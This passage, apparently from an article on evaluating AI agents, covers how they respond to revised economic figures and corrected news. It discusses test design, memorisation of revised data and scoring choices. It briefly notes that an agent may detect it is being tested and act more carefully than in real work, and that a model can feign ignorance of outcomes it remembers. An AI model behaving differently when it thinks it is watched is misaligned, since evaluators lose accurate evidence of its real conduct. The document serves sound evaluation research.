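| 0.7 | Cancellable order or wait | Order | $16,000 | $0 |
| 0.9 | Ordinary order or wait | Order | $16,000 | $0 |
| 0.4 | Cancellable order or wait | Wait | $0 | $8,000 |

The losses are in expected value, so luck doesn't affect the score. A fixed habit of waiting or ordering fails half of the cases.

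The tester should also ask another copy of the agent how likely the port is to be closed. The answer should be the same in the first two rows, which differ only in the cancellation terms.

### A correction that arrives after the order

The last part starts once the agent has placed an order. A few simulated hours later, while the agent is busy with something else, the harbour office announces that the port is open. The announcement appears in the daily notices that the agent normally reads, and nobody points it out. AGIBenchmark is similar, but its agents receive an explicit notice and don't have to undo earlier actions.

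The score should depend on the state of the simulated world at the end. The agent should have cancelled the order once, dropped tomorrow's follow-up order and told the factory manager about the correction, since the manager had heard about the closure from the agent. If the agent fails, the tester can ask whether it saw the announcement and what it now believes about the port. Those questions have to come last, because asking "Is the port open?" could prompt the agent to make the changes it had missed.

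The test should include cases where no repair is needed. In one, the later notice confirms the closure. In another, the port is open but a strike at the usual supplier still justifies the order. In a third, the factory will need the parts next month anyway, and storing them costs $10,000 while cancelling costs $40,000. Without such cases, an agent that cancelled everything at the first sign of a correction would get a perfect score.

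### When the model remembers the revision

Real revision records are useful for testing, but a model's training data may include the revised figures. An agent shown the June 2025 release, which reported 139,000 new jobs for May, might estimate that the revised figure will be 80,000. That could be excellent judgement, or the model's training data may have included the later figure of 13,000.

If an agent remembers the final figures, its mistakes look smaller in the regression. When a share r of its answer comes from the remembered figure and the rest from its usual weighting, the slope shrinks from k − w to (1 − r)(k − w). For example, an agent that takes noisy figures at face value and would have a slope of −0.2 without memory would get −0.1 if r were 0.5.

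*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested GPT-4o's memory by giving it the name of a series and a date. For periods before its training data ended, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 for GDP growth. For later periods, the errors were 0.26 and 0.95. The prompts for growth, inflation and payrolls requested the earliest published estimate, so the results show that a model can recall first releases. It is a bigger problem here if a model remembers the revised figures. Crane and colleagues found that a model's recalled growth rates blend first releases with revised figures, which suggests that this happens.

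Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 didn't work. With this instruction, it was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5 per cent in 97.6 per cent of quarters before that date and 98.0 per cent of those after it. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40 per cent of the time, though there were very few of these. Even a drop in accuracy after 2010 would not have proved that the instruction worked, because a model that has memorized an outcome can still imitate a forecaster who doesn't know it.

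Removing names and dates is unreliable too. GPT-4o read a company's earnings call with the names, numbers, places and dates removed, and correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

In the San Francisco Fed working paper *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) show how much this can distort a test. They asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour from May 2024 to June 2025 to estimate the current month's US inflation. They also asked it the same question about each day from January 2019 to April 2024, telling it to use only what was known on that day. They then compared the accuracy of its estimates with that of the estimates the Cleveland Fed had published at the time.

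| Period | How they asked | Typical error, as a multiple of the Cleveland Fed's | Wrong about the direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 – April 2023 | Afterwards, about months the model had probably trained on | 1.5 | 24% |
| May 2023 – April 2024 | Afterwards, about later months | 3.6 | 67% |
| May 2024 – June 2025 | Live | 2.7 | 54% |

The model never beat the Cleveland Fed, but it looked competitive on the earliest months. One of its answers suggests this was because it was recalling later data. Asked as of May 2021 to predict inflation a year later, the model answered 8.6 per cent in 17.5 per cent of its replies. Inflation had not passed 5 per cent in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.5 per cent.

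Memory may not explain the whole drop, however. The model had no web access, so in the live test it also lacked the recent data that the Cleveland Fed had. When Alam and colleagues gave it search results, its forecasts moved more but did not reliably improve. The model was also old, and the agents in LiveMacroEval, which could search, did much better in live tests.

A pure news series can test for memory. Nobody can predict its revisions from what was known at the time, so if an agent's adjustments to the first figures line up with the later revisions, the agent has probably seen those revisions. The tester should decide before testing what result would disqualify a model. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of how models and share prices respond to news, set such rules in advance, and the models it tested through commercial interfaces failed.

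### Choosing the figures to score against

The ranking of two agents can depend on which release they are scored against. Suppose one agent copies every first figure in the noisy jobs series and another applies the right weight of 0.8. Against the first release, the copier has no error and the other agent is typically off by about 22,000 jobs. Against the final figure, the copier is typically off by 50,000 jobs and the other agent by 45,000.

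In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) tested whether the data that forecasters use as inputs had a similar effect. They predicted US consumer price inflation with eight statistical and machine-learning methods, once from figures as first published and once from revised figures, and scored both against revised inflation. With both sets of figures, the most accurate method was a forecast of no change at three months and gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, at six and twelve months. The ranking of the other methods changed. At twelve months, an ordinary regression on nine inputs came fourth with revised figures and last with the original ones, as its typical error rose from 1.8 to 2.2 percentage points, though even that difference could have been due to chance.

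Agyekum and Obese also found that PCE inflation was the most important of the nine inputs for a model trained on revised data. When the same model was trained on original data, PCE inflation ranked sixth and had about a twentieth as much influence. They suggest that the model learned to ignore the first PCE figures because those figures are so heavily revised.

The revisions they report look too large for that. Their standard deviation is 4.5 points for annual GDP growth and 3.2 for annual PCE inflation. Lubik and Titcomb found 1.55 and 0.49 in recent decades for quarterly rates, which should be revised more than annual ones.

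A change of price base is a more likely cause. Statisticians measure real output in the prices of a chosen year, and moving to a later year raises every level in the series. Suppose output grows by 2 per cent in a year when such a change raises every level by 10 per cent. Dividing this year's first published level by last year's first published level gives growth of 12.2 per cent, so the correct figure of 2 per cent looks like a revision of −10.2 percentage points. Changing the base year of a price index has the opposite effect, because setting the index to 100 in a later year lowers every level.

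The reported revisions fit this pattern. They average −1.8 points for GDP and +1.4 for PCE inflation, and Agyekum and Obese trace the largest one, 15.1 points, to a 2023 overhaul of the national accounts. Revisions were small for payrolls, which have no price base, and for the consumer price index, whose base did not change. If this is right, the model trained on original data ignored PCE inflation because the growth rates were miscalculated, and its behaviour is weak evidence of how far to trust a first PCE figure. A tester can avoid the problem by calculating each growth rate from levels in a single vintage.

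### Ready-made timelines with misleading beginnings

*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamSum, a set of 3,000 invented breaking-news timelines. Each is based on a real article and has four or five short updates, the later ones changing what the early ones suggested. In one, a chipmaker forecasts a 20 per cent rise in profit and later corrects this to a 5 per cent fall. Of the 500 timelines set aside for testing, 235 reverse an outcome and 206 change a number.

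Zou and colleagues used them to study how to fix outdated summaries. In a small check of ten timelines, summaries written from the early updates contained an average of 3.7 outdated claims. Replacing only the suspect passages left 1.7, and rewriting the whole summary left none.

The timelines need additions before they can test discounting. A language model wrote each one around a major change, and the researchers kept those in which the early updates gave little support to the final summary. An agent that distrusted every early claim would therefore do very well. The tester could write a second version of each timeline, with an ending that confirms the early claim, and mix the two versions in a known proportion. For one early claim in ten to fail, the tester would combine 50 original timelines with 450 new ones.

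Some of the changes are also new developments rather than corrections. In a timeline about an awards ceremony, the voting deadline was 18 June until a technical fault led the organisers to extend it. The first report was true when it appeared, so an agent that believed it made no mistake.

An agent that sees a long run of misleading first reports may also infer that it is being tested, and then check sources more carefully than it would in real work. Famous cases have the same weakness. Gemini, for example, recognised the false 2013 report about the White House. Mixing the test cases into routine purchasing work, where most reports are true and need no special care, would make them harder to spot. The tester can also show the record of each case to a separate copy of the agent, ask whether it looks like a test, and compare the agent's behaviour in the cases that do with its behaviour in those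 that don't.

### Replayed, synthetic and live tests

| Type of test | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed: real releases or news from the past | How the agent handles the revisions of real publishers, over many years | The model may remember what happened |
| Synthetic: invented series and stories | Whether the agent uses the right weight, and whether a label or a cancellation fee changes its behaviour | Good results may not carry over to real sources |
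| Live: figures and events not yet settled | How the agent does when nobody knows the answer | Slow, with few corrections in any one month |

Synthetic tests work best for the regression, the matched labels and the repair task, because the tester knows the right answer and can produce thousands of cases. A replay of real vintages can then show whether the same slopes appear with real publishers. The replay should separate periods before and after the model's training data ends. If the slope is near zero before that date and clearly different from zero after it, the model's memory of the data was probably hiding a wrong weight.

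A live test is easy to start, but it has to score the agent's estimates against later revisions, whereas LiveMacroEval scores estimates against the official release. On the morning of each US jobs report, the tester would ask the agent what the new figure will be in the third estimate and after the annual benchmark revision, and store the answers with the date. The company may have replaced the model by the time of the benchmark revision, so the tester should also save the prompts and the data the agent saw, and ask each new model the same questions when it comes out.
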